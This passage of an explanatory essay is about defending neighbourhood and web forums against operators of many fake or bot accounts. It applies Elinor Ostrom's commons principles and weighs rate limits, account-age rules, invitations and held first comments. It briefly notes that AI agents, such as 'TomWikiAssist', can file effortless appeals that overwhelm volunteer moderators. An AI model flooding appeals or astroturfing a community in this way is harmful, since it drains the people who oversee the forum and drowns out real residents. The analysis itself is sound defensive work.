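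This measure also affects honest members. Someone with an urgent question about a side effect has to ask it in a long thread and may get fewer answers. Sellers can still post there too. The measure is easiest to justify when the topic is narrow and the possible harm is serious, as with injectable drugs. In the Mill Lane case, putting every comment about the closure into one thread would be a minor nuisance, but it wouldn't stop fifteen accounts from outnumbering five residents in that thread.

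### Do Ostrom's principles survive cheap accounts?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations and enforced their rules without much outside help. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes eight principles common among the groups that lasted. Three of them concern enforcement. The people who monitor the resource are its users or answer to them. Sanctions are graduated, so first or minor breaches bring small penalties and later or more serious breaches bring larger ones. Members also have a quick, cheap, local way to settle disputes. In Valencia, for example, a court of elected farmers meets weekly outside the cathedral to hear complaints about irrigation water.

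Unlike a farmer who takes too much water, a banned operator can return under a new identity. A new Reddit account costs about 9 cents at the advertised price mentioned earlier. If each account lasts for ten posts before the moderators ban it, the operator makes a profit as long as each post is worth more than a cent.

Graduated sanctions lose the most force when an operator can easily replace an account. A warning matters to a member who is known to her neighbours and wants to stay. An operator can use the same warning to learn what the moderators noticed, and can open a new account more easily than wait out a week's suspension. A forum should keep graduated sanctions for members who have something to lose, and restrict suspicious new accounts at once, provided that it can quickly lift the restriction. Newcomers will then be treated more harshly than regulars for the same conduct, which is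 unfair. The forum should limit this unfairness by hiding their comments until someone has checked them, instead of banning them.

Residents of a neighborhood can do some of the monitoring on its forum because they know the street. They are more likely than any software to notice when an account mentions a school crossing guard in years when the school had none. But residents cannot see login records or votes, and the moderators who can see them need to answer to the members. A forum could publish how many accounts it restricted, on what kind of evidence, and how many appeals succeeded.

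People can still dispute decisions easily, but this also helps the operators of AI agents. TomWikiAssist's complaint took its operator almost no effort, while volunteers had to read it and respond. An agent could appeal every decision at great length. The forum can limit each case to one short appeal and, if doubt remains, let the member ask an existing member to vouch for them. On a town forum, a neighbour can vouch for Lanewatcher. Members of a worldwide forum don't have neighbours there who can do this, and they may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

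Ostrom's list also includes clear boundaries around who may use the resource. The other principles depend on this one because a penalty has to follow the person who broke the rule. Reddit's human verification does little to ensure this, since one person can unlock several accounts.

Digg, a site that ranks links by members' votes, relaunched in early 2026 and closed again within months. The company blamed automated accounts that it couldn't keep out. A new site also has to draw people away from Reddit, so bots may not be the whole explanation. But such a site is especially vulnerable to bots, because a false vote changes what everybody sees and includes no text that a suspicious reader could examine.

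### Raising the price of a new account

A community can make it harder for banned operators to return, and rate limits do this with the least harm to honest people. If each account may post three comments a day, an operator who wants to post 45 needs fifteen accounts, while few residents would reach the limit. The limit should be looser for replies to direct questions, or a newcomer whose proposal attracts twenty questions couldn't answer them all that day.

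A minimum account age is less effective than it looks. Suppose members must wait 30 days before they can post. An operator who registers one account every day has to wait for the first month, but after that another account becomes eligible every day. Every genuine newcomer, however, has to wait the full 30 days. Someone who hears about the Mill Lane closure a week before the vote could not post before it, even if her driveway is on the lane. An operator can also avoid the wait by buying old accounts if the forum and its rule rely on the date an account was registered with the platform rather than the date it joined the forum.

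If a forum requires a certain number of approving votes before someone can post freely, the operator's other accounts can supply them, while a newcomer with an unpopular opinion may never collect enough. Requiring an invitation is a stronger safeguard than requiring votes, because the forum can hold members responsible for the people they bring in. But invitations favour residents who already have friends on the forum, and would tend to keep whatever majority it started with.

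For Mill Lane, the best entry barrier is probably to let anyone write immediately but hold an account's first two or three comments until a moderator has read them. The resident with the driveway would wait a few hours instead of a month. An operator can still get through by posting harmless comments first, but has to do so again after every ban. New accounts could wait longer before voting in polls, because fifteen accounts voting can do more damage than fifteen comments, and a moderator has nothing to read. New residents would then be unable to vote in their first weeks, so the forum should let a member who knows them lift the restriction early.
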